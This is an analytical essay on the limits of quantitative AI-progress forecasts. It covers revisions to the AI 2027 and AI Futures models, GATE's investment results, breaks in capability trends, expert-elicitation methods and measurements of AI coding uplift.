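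Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, replied that this test changes the curve. In their view the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time, which shifts the whole curve later. They are right. Extended backwards, their rule gives AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon a doubling time of about 16 years, and it would need some 160 years to reach 15 minutes. But the reply adds no support for the date of the infinite horizon. The time until then is the starting doubling time divided by the rate of shrinkage, which the original model set to a single number. A rate of 5% would put the infinite horizon 90 months away, and 15% would put it 30 months away.

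Titotal's criticism of the fit is stronger. Two three-parameter curves fit METR's data about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other predicted a horizon of only a few months. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that one can draw many different lines through the same data. About a dozen noisy measurements aren't enough to determine which curve is right.

The case for acceleration therefore has to come from theory. Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that their original reasoning was underdeveloped and that the recent speed-up in the trend was not strong evidence. They still thought they should have given faster-than-exponential growth a probability above 45%. Their main argument is that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

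They tested the idea by imagining human programmers who work at 100 times normal speed. Suppose a programmer succeeds on only 2% of attempts at a task but can recognise success. With 100 attempts in the time allowed, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%, above the 80% threshold. If that holds for tasks of every length, the horizon is infinite. The weak point is the assumption that attempts are independent, since a programmer who lacks a necessary skill will fail all 100 times.

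Lifland's experience of coding suggested that the effect that bends the curve becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what the estimates implied for the model, he found the chosen curve too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. If shrinkage starts at a one-month horizon, as in the last row of the table, the wait for a ten-year horizon is 66 months, much closer to the steady case than to the original curve. He kept the original curve because he couldn't find a better one that was equally simple.

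An early bend has since gained some support for one kind of work, software tasks that are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that growth on these tasks is already well into the faster-than-exponential regime, because AI can keep noticing its mistakes and recovering from them. The same piece describes AI as limited by poor judgment on many other kinds of task, which a superhuman coder would also have to do.

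Titotal also thought that people shouldn't base life decisions on models without strong theory or validation against data. Lifland answered that leaving something out is an assumption too. Someone deciding whether to go to law school who ignores advanced AI as too speculative is acting as if it were far away. Similarly, using a plain exponential curve in a model sets the shrinkage to exactly zero. This is a good reason to include a mechanism for which there is no data, but not a reason to trust any particular value for it. It would support a range of shrinkage rates and starting points better than a 10% rule that starts immediately.

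Fixing all the problems that titotal and another critic had pointed out, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The original 80% interval, from 2025 to 2039, contained the new median, so it was a better guide for readers than the most likely year.

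### Revisions to the AI Futures Model

When the AI Futures Project replaced this model in December 2025, the date moved again. With each model's parameters at their medians, the superhuman coder went from January 2027 to December 2031. The group broke the five years down as follows:

- about two years from the modelling errors and the over-optimistic interpolation method described earlier
- about one year from adding experimental compute, which the old model had left out
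- about one year from slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and staff
- about one year from new parameter estimates, of which 0.6 years reflected measured progress on the 80% time horizon

At least three of the five years thus came from changes to equations or code, such as fixing the interpolation bug. With a speed-up of 1.1 now and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives, the old code gave a speed-up of 3.06 at the halfway point, whereas the intended formula gave 1.87.

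The new model gives a 9% chance that the superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date, down from 50% under the old model eight months earlier. Measured progress over those months explains little of the drop. If the old parameter ranges had covered everything the group was unsure about, a change this large should have been rare.

The projected speed of progress after that milestone changed for a similar reason. In the old model's median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model, which derives the pace from improvements in research taste, only 17% of runs accelerate at least that quickly.

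In August 2026 the group made another structural change to the simulation, adding the time a company needs to retrain its models before it can use a new algorithm during the period of rapid progress. This made that period somewhat longer and very fast transitions less likely. The change required no new data, since everyone already knew that training takes time. But no parameter range could have accounted for the delay, because every earlier simulation run left it out.

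Leaving out the growing difficulty of research, the compute needed for experiments and the time needed for training made simulated progress too fast. The remaining errors may not point the same way, because the model also leaves out the automation of chip design and production, which would speed progress up. The size of the revisions is more informative than their direction, since the predicted date moved by several years when it was only a few years away. The structural uncertainty in April 2025 was probably at least that large, because the current equations may also be wrong.

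### Rival models and allowances for error

One remedy is to run models with different structures and report all the results, but this works only if the models differ in the part that might be wrong. Lifland and Jurkovic published a second method, which started from a benchmark of AI research tasks and added up the gaps between that benchmark and a superhuman coder. The estimate for one of those gaps used the same time-horizon extrapolation as the first method. Lifland's median forecast was 2027 with one method and 2028 with the other, and his revisions in May 2025 moved both by two years. The agreement between the time-horizon, uplift and revenue versions of the AI Futures Model in August 2026 has a similar weakness, because all three use the same simulation.

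A modeller can sometimes combine the rival structures in a single equation. For the two capability equations, this would be C = T × min(A, kT), where k is the ratio of A to T above which better algorithms stop helping. Setting k to 1 gives the min equation, and a very large k gives A × T. If A and T start out equal and A then grows 100-fold with T fixed, capability doesn't change when k is 1, rises 10-fold when k is 10, and rises 100-fold when k is 100 or more.

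This lets a sensitivity analysis show the effect of the structural choice, but modellers still have to choose a range for k, and past progress rules out only values low enough to have already slowed it. Cunningham and colleagues ask for measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several scales, which would help narrow the range. Companies could provide them by training old and new algorithms at several budgets and publishing the comparison.

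Modellers can account for errors that no one has thought of only by making an explicit allowance for them. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder later and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo left his median where it was and widened the distribution in both directions. Widening seems the better default for an unknown error, because moving the median requires a view about which way the model is wrong. Lifland had such a view because his similar adjustment to the April 2025 model had turned out well.

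These allowances would be easier to argue about if forecasters explained how they arrived at them. For example, the cut from 70% to 60% for an Automated Coder by January 2030 would follow from a 20% chance that the equations are badly wrong and, if they are, a 20% chance that the milestone arrives by then. A critic could dispute either of those estimates but has no way to check an unexplained ten-point cut.

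## Whether matching past trends supports claims about the future

Forecasters could make smaller allowances for unknown errors if they had good reason to trust their equations. One natural reason is that the equations reproduce the past. If a simulation started in 2015 gives about the right compute, investment and revenue for 2025, it may also be about right for 2035.

### The argument from past fit

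Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The model matches past data on compute, investment and revenue.
2. The mechanisms that produced those data will keep operating.
3. The parameter values that fit the past will also govern the future.
4. The model correctly represents mechanisms that were too weak to affect the past data but will matter later.

A model's projections should be roughly right if the model fits past data, the mechanisms behind past progress continue, and its parameters stay constant. Comparing the model with past data supports only the first of these claims. There is decent evidence that the mechanisms will continue for a few years, since companies still build better systems by buying chips and looking for better methods. Constant parameters are harder to defend, because the returns to research may change with scale and with the mix of labour and compute.

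The premise about weak mechanisms has the least support, because AI did almost none of the AI research in most of the years modellers fit to. Estimates of algorithmic progress mostly cover 2012 to 2024. OpenAI reports that even at the start of 2026, its median researcher by agent use was using coding agents only modestly. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI sped up research engineering by about 1.4 times at that date, and later by 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic. The growth-ratio method of estimating r has the same gap because it relies on the same years.

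A small example shows how little we can learn from those years. Suppose two models agree that AI made algorithmic research 2% faster at the end of 2024, but this gain doubles every year in one model and every four months in the other. In both, algorithmic efficiency would triple each year without AI. The table gives the speed of research relative to research without AI.

| End of | Addition doubles every 12 months | Addition doubles every 4 months |
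|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 2025 | 1.04 | 1.16 |
| 2026 | 1.08 | 2.3 |
| 2027 | 1.16 | 11 |

From 2019 to 2024, efficiency grows more than 700-fold in both models, and the two totals differ by about 2%. That difference is too small to detect when published estimates of progress in a single year range from threefold to tenfold. A modeller therefore can't choose between the columns based on even a perfect fit to six years of data, and needs other evidence, such as experiments on how much AI speeds up researchers.

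### GATE and the $25 trillion

GATE is a useful test case because some of its outputs are quantities that economists already measure. It has three modules that form a loop. The AI development module converts spending on chips, chip factories, data centres and research into effective compute. The automation module converts effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them. The macroeconomic module combines human and AI labour with capital to produce output, part of which pays for more AI. The model leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI, so AI drives almost all the acceleration in its results.

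A parameter called ρ sets how much the tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest, which economists call a Baumol effect. The default value of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, the figure Tadepalli borrowed. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, expected Baumol effects to restrain growth more than they did. With the default settings, world growth may pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70%.

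The default simulation puts world economic growth at 23% in 2027, compared with about 3% a year recently. At 23%, output would double in a little over three years instead of 23. The simulation also puts the best level of AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion, which is about 24% of world output and close to what the world invests in everything, including houses, roads and factories. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects of all kinds that year.

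GATE doesn't match current investment, and Potlogea and Ho consider the 23% figure extremely unlikely. They built the model for qualitative insight and don't offer either number as a forecast. They still have to account for the gap, and they consider two possible explanations.

One reading of the result is that the world invests far too little in AI. Workers earn about $50 trillion a year worldwide, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that, so enormous spending to develop it sooner could pay off. Investors may hold back because others would get the benefits, because they fear regulation or taxes, or because they don't know what it will cost to automate physical work. The other reading is that the model is wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main cause, but they think the result should make people at least somewhat more inclined to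 believe that investment is too low.

To see what might tame the results, they tried three add-ons:

- a gap between what AI research is worth to society and what its developers capture, set at a factor of ten
- uncertainty among investors, who see a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks
- a labour market in which workers whose tasks are automated never move to other tasks

Adding the gap in captured value barely changed simulated investment in 2025. Adding investor uncertainty cut that investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still around 40 times what the four companies spent. With all three add-ons active, simulated growth reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and still became explosive around full automation.

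That result is evidence that the model is wrong, at least about investment. If the two most obvious reasons for caution leave such a large gap, something the model omits must be restraining investors. It might be a mistake that all investors share, but showing this would require evidence from outside the model. Otherwise any modeller could explain away a failed prediction by saying that people had acted mistakenly.

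Potlogea and Ho stopped adding constraints partly because they worried about "forcing the model to produce a particular desired outcome." The worry is well founded, because with enough friction GATE could match both 3% growth and $400 billion of investment and pass a test of past fit. But the match would come from the added friction, and nobody would know how strong that friction will be when AI can do half of all work. An untuned model that doesn't fit past data is in some ways more informative than a tuned one that does, because the poor fit shows that the model is missing something.

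In one of the outside reviews of GATE that Epoch AI published on its website, an economist recommended publication but objected to the constant ρ. AI systems that now do routine tasks make experienced staff more valuable, but later systems may supervise or replace them. If so, ρ changes over time, and the reviewer thought many of the qualitative predictions might be fragile. This is an objection to the premise that past parameter values will hold in the future. The reviewer also asked how the conclusions would change if trends such as the doubling of software efficiency roughly every 16 months were S-shaped curves that still look exponential.

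Another reviewer, with a background in AI forecasting, thought GATE was far too conservative. The review, also published by Epoch AI, objects to "fatal assumptions" about the returns to software research, which the reviewer thinks amount to ignoring AI that outperforms people in speed or quality. The reviewer's median scenario was much more aggressive than GATE's 95th percentile.

Potlogea and Ho take some comfort from being criticised from both sides, and conclude that people should avoid extreme confidence either way. But the two sets of errors may not cancel out. Slow adoption and the difficulty of building robots matter most in the next few years, while feedback in software research matters most once AI can do the research. GATE could therefore predict change that is much too fast for 2027 and too slow for the years after full automation. A software intelligence explosion in the usual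 sense can't occur in GATE, because software can only improve many thousandfold within a year if the entire economy also grows at rates such as 1,000% a year.

### Davidson's model after three years

Davidson's 2023 model gave a date of 2040 for human-level AI. New data on compute and algorithms moved that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, with no change to the equations. GATE, which estimates the compute requirement in the same way, gives a date of 2034 with its median parameters, according to the AI Futures Project.

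The error was therefore in the inputs, which people can measure. The parameter ranges did not capture it well either. The Monte Carlo analysis published with Davidson's model gave only a 10% chance of full automation by 2029, and about three years later the updated median is not far from that date. A shift that the ranges made fairly unlikely happened quickly, though one such case can't show whether the ranges were too narrow.

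The revision also doesn't support the model's feedback mechanism. Updating the inputs to match recent history guarantees that the model matches it. A test would have to run the 2023 equations with the actual investment and compute of the past three years, then compare an output that nobody adjusted, such as the share of AI research that AI now does, with its observed value. People most want to check the date of full automation, but there is no actual date to compare it with yet.

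The AI Futures Project takes a more favourable view of the method, which estimates how much compute an AI needs by comparing it with the human brain. It calls the method's track record "surprisingly good". In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used versions of it to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s, which now looks better than what most of their contemporaries would have said. But Hans Moravec used the same method in 1988 to predict 2010, then revised his estimate to 2040 in 1999. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's much more detailed version gave a median of 2050. When a method's predictions span 40 years, some will probably be close, and nobody in 2000 could have known which version to trust.

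### How independent are the three anchors?

The AI Futures Model can now use any of three past trends, called anchors, to estimate what an Automated Coder requires. These are the time horizon, coding uplift and the leading AI company's annual revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the ECI. One author chose his parameter values before seeing the dates they produced. All three anchors gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident.

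The trends come from different sources: the time horizon from METR's tests, uplift largely from surveys and experiments, and revenue from company finances. An error in METR's tasks therefore wouldn't affect the revenue figures, and the agreement is some evidence about how far away the Automated Coder is in capability. But each anchor sets only the level of effective compute required. Whichever anchor is used, the same simulation projects how quickly effective compute will grow and how much AI will speed up the research.

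Suppose all three anchors put the Automated Coder 30 ECI points ahead of today's best model. At the current pace of 15 points a year, it arrives in two years. If the pace drops to 10 points a year, it arrives in three, and the anchors still agree. Their agreement therefore doesn't test the part they share, which includes the feedback from AI to AI research.

Fast growth also makes it easier than it looks for the three trends to give similar dates. When the time horizon doubles every four months, setting the target ten times too high delays the date by only 13 months. The same error causes a delay of about 17 months for uplift minus one, if it doubles every five months, and for revenue, if it grows fivefold a year. Someone could guess all three targets badly and still get dates within a year or two of each other. Only very large disagreements about a target, such as whether an Automated Coder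 needs a time horizon of a month or a century, move the date by much more.

Revenue also shows how a trend can fit the past and still be a poor guide to the future. Leading AI companies' revenue was around $20 billion a year in late 2025 and growing about 4.1-fold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the output of the whole world economy, at the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project points out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, though it thinks AI might be an exception because in principle AI can do everything. Past data can't settle whether it is. The group's members expected growth to slow soon and used a median of five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years.

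### The trends that broke

In November 2026, OpenAI released pretraining loss figures for its models that outsiders had not seen before, and the data contained a sharp break. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text after pretraining. Researchers often report it as perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss. Pachocki (2026) published the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* because he wanted developers to use them as a shared safety measure.

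In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the log-perplexity of the released models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Someone extending the earlier line would have expected a fall of 0.022 over the following year, which takes about seven weeks on the later line.

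Modellers did not fit their simulations to this series because it was secret. They used public estimates of pretraining progress, such as threefold a year, which are supposed to track the same process. If the break is real, those estimates describe a period that has ended, at least at OpenAI.

Several other series have changed slope. The first two dates below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the third comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic.

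| Series | Slope changed | New pace compared with old |
|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score from any company | April 2024 | 1.9 times |
| METR's time horizon | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's internal version of the ECI | October 2025 | about 2 times |
| OpenAI's log-perplexity on its own code | February 2026 | 7.1 times |

A growth rate fitted before any of these dates would have been too low afterwards. The list is selective, however, because people notice and write about breaks more than steady trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three of four measures, but not on the fourth, a coding benchmark where models get five attempts and no outside tools. In 2026, OpenAI's loss data broke trend while the ECI and METR's own index did not, so a simulation calibrated to loss would need revising but one calibrated to the ECI would not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår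 förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has suggested models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which might explain the discrepancy.

The 2024 breaks came around the time companies introduced reasoning models and began to rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. The argument from past fit clearly fails here because reinforcement learning had contributed little to the earlier trend. Nobody could have estimated its effect from that trend, and a model that left it out would have fitted the data up to 2023 just as well.

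The timing makes it harder to explain the 2026 break in the same way, with AI research assistance as the newly important mechanism. The slope changed in February, but OpenAI's agents didn't work more total hours than its human researchers until June. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released a model around March 2026 that combined two years of research. It then did several larger training runs in quick succession with compute it already had. If this is right, the steep line is a catch-up, and extending it into 2027 would be as mistaken as extending the flat one into 2026 was.

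Measurement problems may account for part of the break. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the sample of test text is small and that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into pieces, which came with GPT-4o in 2024. That change could have made the early line look too flat, but it could hardly have caused a bend in 2026. He also notes that loss hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. The reason is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

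### One acceleration, several mechanisms

Anthropic's case is better documented, because METR's investigators had access to internal data. They found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and they attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. So AI's acceleration of its own development, which was barely visible in the data until 2025, may already have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic.

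Other mechanisms could also explain the doubling. The public can't check METR's reasons for crediting AI, because Anthropic had them redacted, along with most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses public information to estimate what the doubling implies. Training compute also contributes to capability, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so their labour would have to speed up even more, around tenfold by now. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about twelvefold.

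Her calculation assumes that compute for experiments didn't grow unusually fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Counting the extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to under half. In his equation, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. For progress to run 2.5 times as fast with no extra compute, labour would have to rise 5.3-fold. If the company also doubled its research compute relative to the old trend, a threefold rise in labour would be enough, and outsiders, who see only the overall speedup, couldn't tell the two cases apart.

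The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), proposes another cause for the break in Anthropic's ECI scores. OpenAI's scores had a similar twofold break in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it, and Anthropic's had none at that time. Each company has had one break, so Anthropic's may just be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning arriving a year or so later than OpenAI's.

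These explanations lead to very different forecasts. If Anthropic was catching up on reinforcement learning, its pace should stay at the new level. If the acceleration came in large part from extra research compute, it can last only while that compute keeps growing unusually fast. If AI labour was responsible, the acceleration could compound. A model built on any of the three could match Anthropic's record so far.

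Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks what the doubling implies for each link in the feedback loop. He concludes that more capable AI adds much more research labour than he had thought. If it doesn't, a given amount of research effort must produce more progress than expected to explain the faster pace. He updated only slightly on whether extra labour can make up for missing compute, because the doubling rules out very tight compute limits but not ones that take effect later. This seems the right way to use a fit, since it constrains the combined strength of the links over the observed range but leaves open how each link behaves beyond it.

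### Climate models and World3

Earth scientists had a similar argument about their own simulations in the 1990s. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argued that numerical models of natural systems cannot be verified, meaning proven true, which is a much stronger standard than checking code. Natural systems are open, so influences outside the model can always affect them. Different models can also produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel. A good match with observations therefore confirms a model only to a degree. The same limits apply to simulations of AI companies, whose progress also depends on courts, export rules and investors' moods.

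Like simulations of AI trajectories, climate models represent an open system, but there is much more reason to trust them outside the observed range. They rest on physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, that hold at temperatures the modern world hasn't yet reached. Clouds and other small-scale processes still require fitted approximations, so physical laws don't fully determine the models' results.

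Climate models also have a record of projections that can be checked. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Zeke Hausfather, Henri Drake, Tristan Abbott and Gavin Schmidt, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with observations. Some of the others had assumed the wrong growth in greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate, and correcting for this raised the count to 14. The correction resembles the update to Davidson's inputs, except that the climate researchers could compare the corrected projections with measured warming, which had played no part in the correction.

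The economic side of climate modelling is closer to the AI case. Models that estimate the cost of climate change contain a damage function, an equation for how much economic output is lost at a given level of warming. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), Robert Pindyck argued that these equations had no basis in theory or data, least of all for the large temperature rises that matter most. He thought the models gave a misleading impression of precision and were close to useless for policy.

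Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, economists who reviewed the US government's use of such models in 2017, defended continuing to use them and called for better research on damages to inform them. Regulators have to put some value on a tonne of carbon dioxide, and a published model at least lets others see and correct how they got it. This is an equally good reason to write down GATE's equations, but it doesn't answer Pindyck's complaint about the numbers. The equations for AI's effect on AI research are much more like a damage function than like the conservation of energy.

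World3 offers the longest test of a feedback model of society. This system-dynamics model was the basis for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which warned that continued growth would end in a decline in industrial output, food and population during the twenty-first century. In *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), William Nordhaus criticized World3's immediate predecessor, a model by Forrester. He showed that its population equation conflicted with evidence that birth rates fall as countries get richer, and that modest changes to its assumptions about technology and substitution could change the outcome completely. His objection to the population equation is a structure test of the kind Barlas recommended, and matching past totals would not have answered it.

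Half a century later, Gaya Herrington's *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021) compared four World3 scenarios with data on population, food, industrial output, pollution and other variables. The two that matched best were one in which pollution causes a collapse and one in which new technology prevents the collapse but milder declines still occur. The scenario that had matched best in earlier comparisons was no longer one of the best two. The scenarios often still differed only slightly, because they had not yet had much time to diverge.

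## Expert judgment as a source of parameter values

When several values of a parameter fit past data equally well, somebody has to choose one, and in AI modelling this is often the modeller. Davidson and Houlden's range for the software ceiling and the AI Futures Model's values for research taste both rest largely on their developers' judgment. How far such values can be trusted depends on the question, on who answers it, and on whether anyone has checked that person's earlier answers.

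### What to ask

An expert can supply a single value, such as "coding uplift is 2 today", or a range, usually as a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which a Monte Carlo simulation needs. An expert can also estimate a response, such as how much more progress a team would make with twice the researchers or twice the compute. Response questions suit feedback models because nobody has an intuition about λ, but a research manager has probably watched teams grow and shrink.

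The modeller still has to convert the manager's answer into a parameter value. If a manager thinks that doubling the staff on fixed compute would bring 15% more progress, the elasticity of progress with respect to labour is log₂(1.15), or 0.20. If the manager says 25%, the elasticity is 0.32. Few managers could tell those two cases apart, but if the elasticity stays constant, a hundred times the labour speeds up progress 2.5-fold at the lower value and 4.4-fold at the higher one.

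### Cooke's classical model

Engineers and regulators have faced this problem with reactor accidents and volcanic eruptions. The best-known protocol is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). It goes roughly like this:

1. The analyst defines each unknown quantity so exactly that an observation could in principle settle it.
2. The analyst picks the experts and writes ten or more test questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts don't.
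3. After some practice, each expert works alone and gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for every quantity, test questions included.
4. The analyst scores the experts on the test questions and uses the scores to weight their answers to the real ones.

Some other protocols add a discussion, after which the experts revise their answers in private.

The main score measures statistical accuracy. If an expert's percentiles are right, 5% of the true answers should fall below the range, 45% in the lower half, 45% in the upper half and 5% above. The analyst compares these shares, p, with the observed shares, s, over N questions:

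2N × Σ s × ln(s/p)

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would produce a mismatch at least this large, which the analyst calculates from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. If 1, 4, 5 and 0 of an expert's ten answers fall into the four bands, the score is 0.68. If the counts are 0, 2, 4 and 4, as might happen with someone who keeps underestimating AI progress, the score is 0.006. Narrow ranges also increase an expert's weight, but not nearly enough to make up for a hundredfold difference in this score, and an analyst using the usual cutoff of 0.05 would give the second expert no weight.

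Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this weighting in 2017 on 33 earlier studies. They scored experts on some of each study's test questions and checked the combined answers on the rest. The weighted answers did better than equally weighted ones in 26 studies. But that only shows performance carries over from one test question to another. Whether it carries over to the unknown quantity depends on how similar that quantity is to the test questions.

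### Test questions for a regime nobody has seen

No one can write a test question about AI research without humans and also know the answer. The best available substitute is a question that takes the same kind of reasoning. Asking for next year's top ECI score wouldn't do, because an expert can answer it well by extending a line. A feedback model needs people who can judge what happens when one input grows far more than the others. Some questions come closer to that:

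- A company multiplied one team's compute and left its staff alone. How much did the team's output change?
- Here are the gains from a new architecture in small training runs. What is the gain with a hundred times the compute?
- Agents made a training script this much faster for the first $1,000. How much faster was it after $10,000?

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments could supply some answers to the second question, and METR's agent experiments could supply some to the third, provided the experts hadn't read them. The companies hold most of the other answers. Even a full set would test extrapolation over perhaps two orders of magnitude, while a software intelligence explosion might involve five. It would still identify experts whose ranges are much too narrow, which seems reason enough to collect it.

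### Measuring coding uplift

Coding uplift should be easier to estimate, since it already exists and people can run experiments on it, but estimates still range from about 1 to 4.

In METR's first trial, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when allowed to use AI. They believed AI had made them faster, and overestimated its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers listed the tasks they meant to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. These are speed-ups of 1/0.82 = 1.22 and 1/0.96 = 1.04, which is where the range "1.04 to 1.2" comes from. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

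METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

A trial can greatly understate the uplift from AI if developers withhold some of their tasks. Suppose that 30 of every 100 hours of a developer's unaided work go to tasks that AI makes ten times as fast, and that AI speeds up the rest by a factor of 1.04. The 100 hours shrink to about 70, a true uplift of 1.42. If the developer never submits the tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial will measure an uplift of only 1.04.

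METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses a newer design in which no one has to give up AI. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and all worked on making the same fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. This comparison is close to what the feedback condition requires, since that condition concerns the extra research effort from a better model, not from AI as a whole. But the study was a pilot with a single task, and AI is strongest on tasks like this one that have a clear score to optimise.

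### Asking people how much faster they are

Surveys are cheaper and give higher numbers. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about the value of the work were only 1.4 to 2 times. The gap could arise because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic found that 8.6% of the tasks its staff gave to its coding agent were small fixes that people usually put off. Counting the hours such a fix would have taken by hand overstates its value.

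Even the value figures are probably somewhat high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiastic users may have been more likely to reply. METR's staff, who know about the earlier 40-point error, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

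The fourfold figure comes from a poll of about 130 staff on Anthropic's messaging system, reported in the system card (safety documentation) that the company published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its meaning is unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one literal reading, that the company would do equally well if its technical staff gave up AI and did four hours of work in every hour. The system card also put AI's effect on the overall pace of progress "well short of" a doubling. If the pace of progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55, a common assumption, fourfold labour would make progress 2.1 times as fast. So either the exponent is too high or staff were reporting something less than a fourfold gain in research labour. The surveys in the system cards for two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, had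 fewer than 20 respondents each. METR (2026) criticised the survey in the company's February 2026 risk report for its size, framing and coarse questions.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate AI's effect on researchers' output without self-reports. Kwa used Anthropic's announcement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took a share β of researchers' time before AI, and code and other work combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1, their output rises 8^β-fold, or 2.83-fold if β is 0.5. The estimate changes little for elasticities between 0.5 and 2, because researchers who couldn't use the extra code wouldn't have written so much of it.

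The estimate varies considerably with the share β, from 1.9 at β = 0.3 to 4.3 at β = 0.7. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, so a method meant to replace expert judgment depends on a small, informal poll. AI may also write longer code for the same job. Correcting for that, and for AI helping most with unimportant code, lowers the estimate to about 2. Kwa settled on 2.5, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

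### How the evidence became "2 and five months"

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Model's developers, had most of this evidence when he set the present uplift at 2. Besides METR's figures and the fourfold survey, he gave weight to Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour in general. He used no formula, but 2 is close to Kwa's cautious figure and to the top of METR's value range.

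Kokotajlo adjusted the doubling time twice. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. Because Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date, Kokotajlo dated it to when Anthropic's earlier trend would have reached the same level, which lengthened the interval to about a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months. He then raised the doubling time to five months because Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, another of the forecasting model's developers, had the sense that it was longer.

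Kokotajlo argued that staff exaggeration wouldn't matter much here unless it was growing. It may well be growing, since better AI makes more low-value work worth starting. If the 1.25 was right but the 4 should have been 2, uplift minus one doubled only twice over the stretched interval, or about every six months. That would make five months a fair choice.

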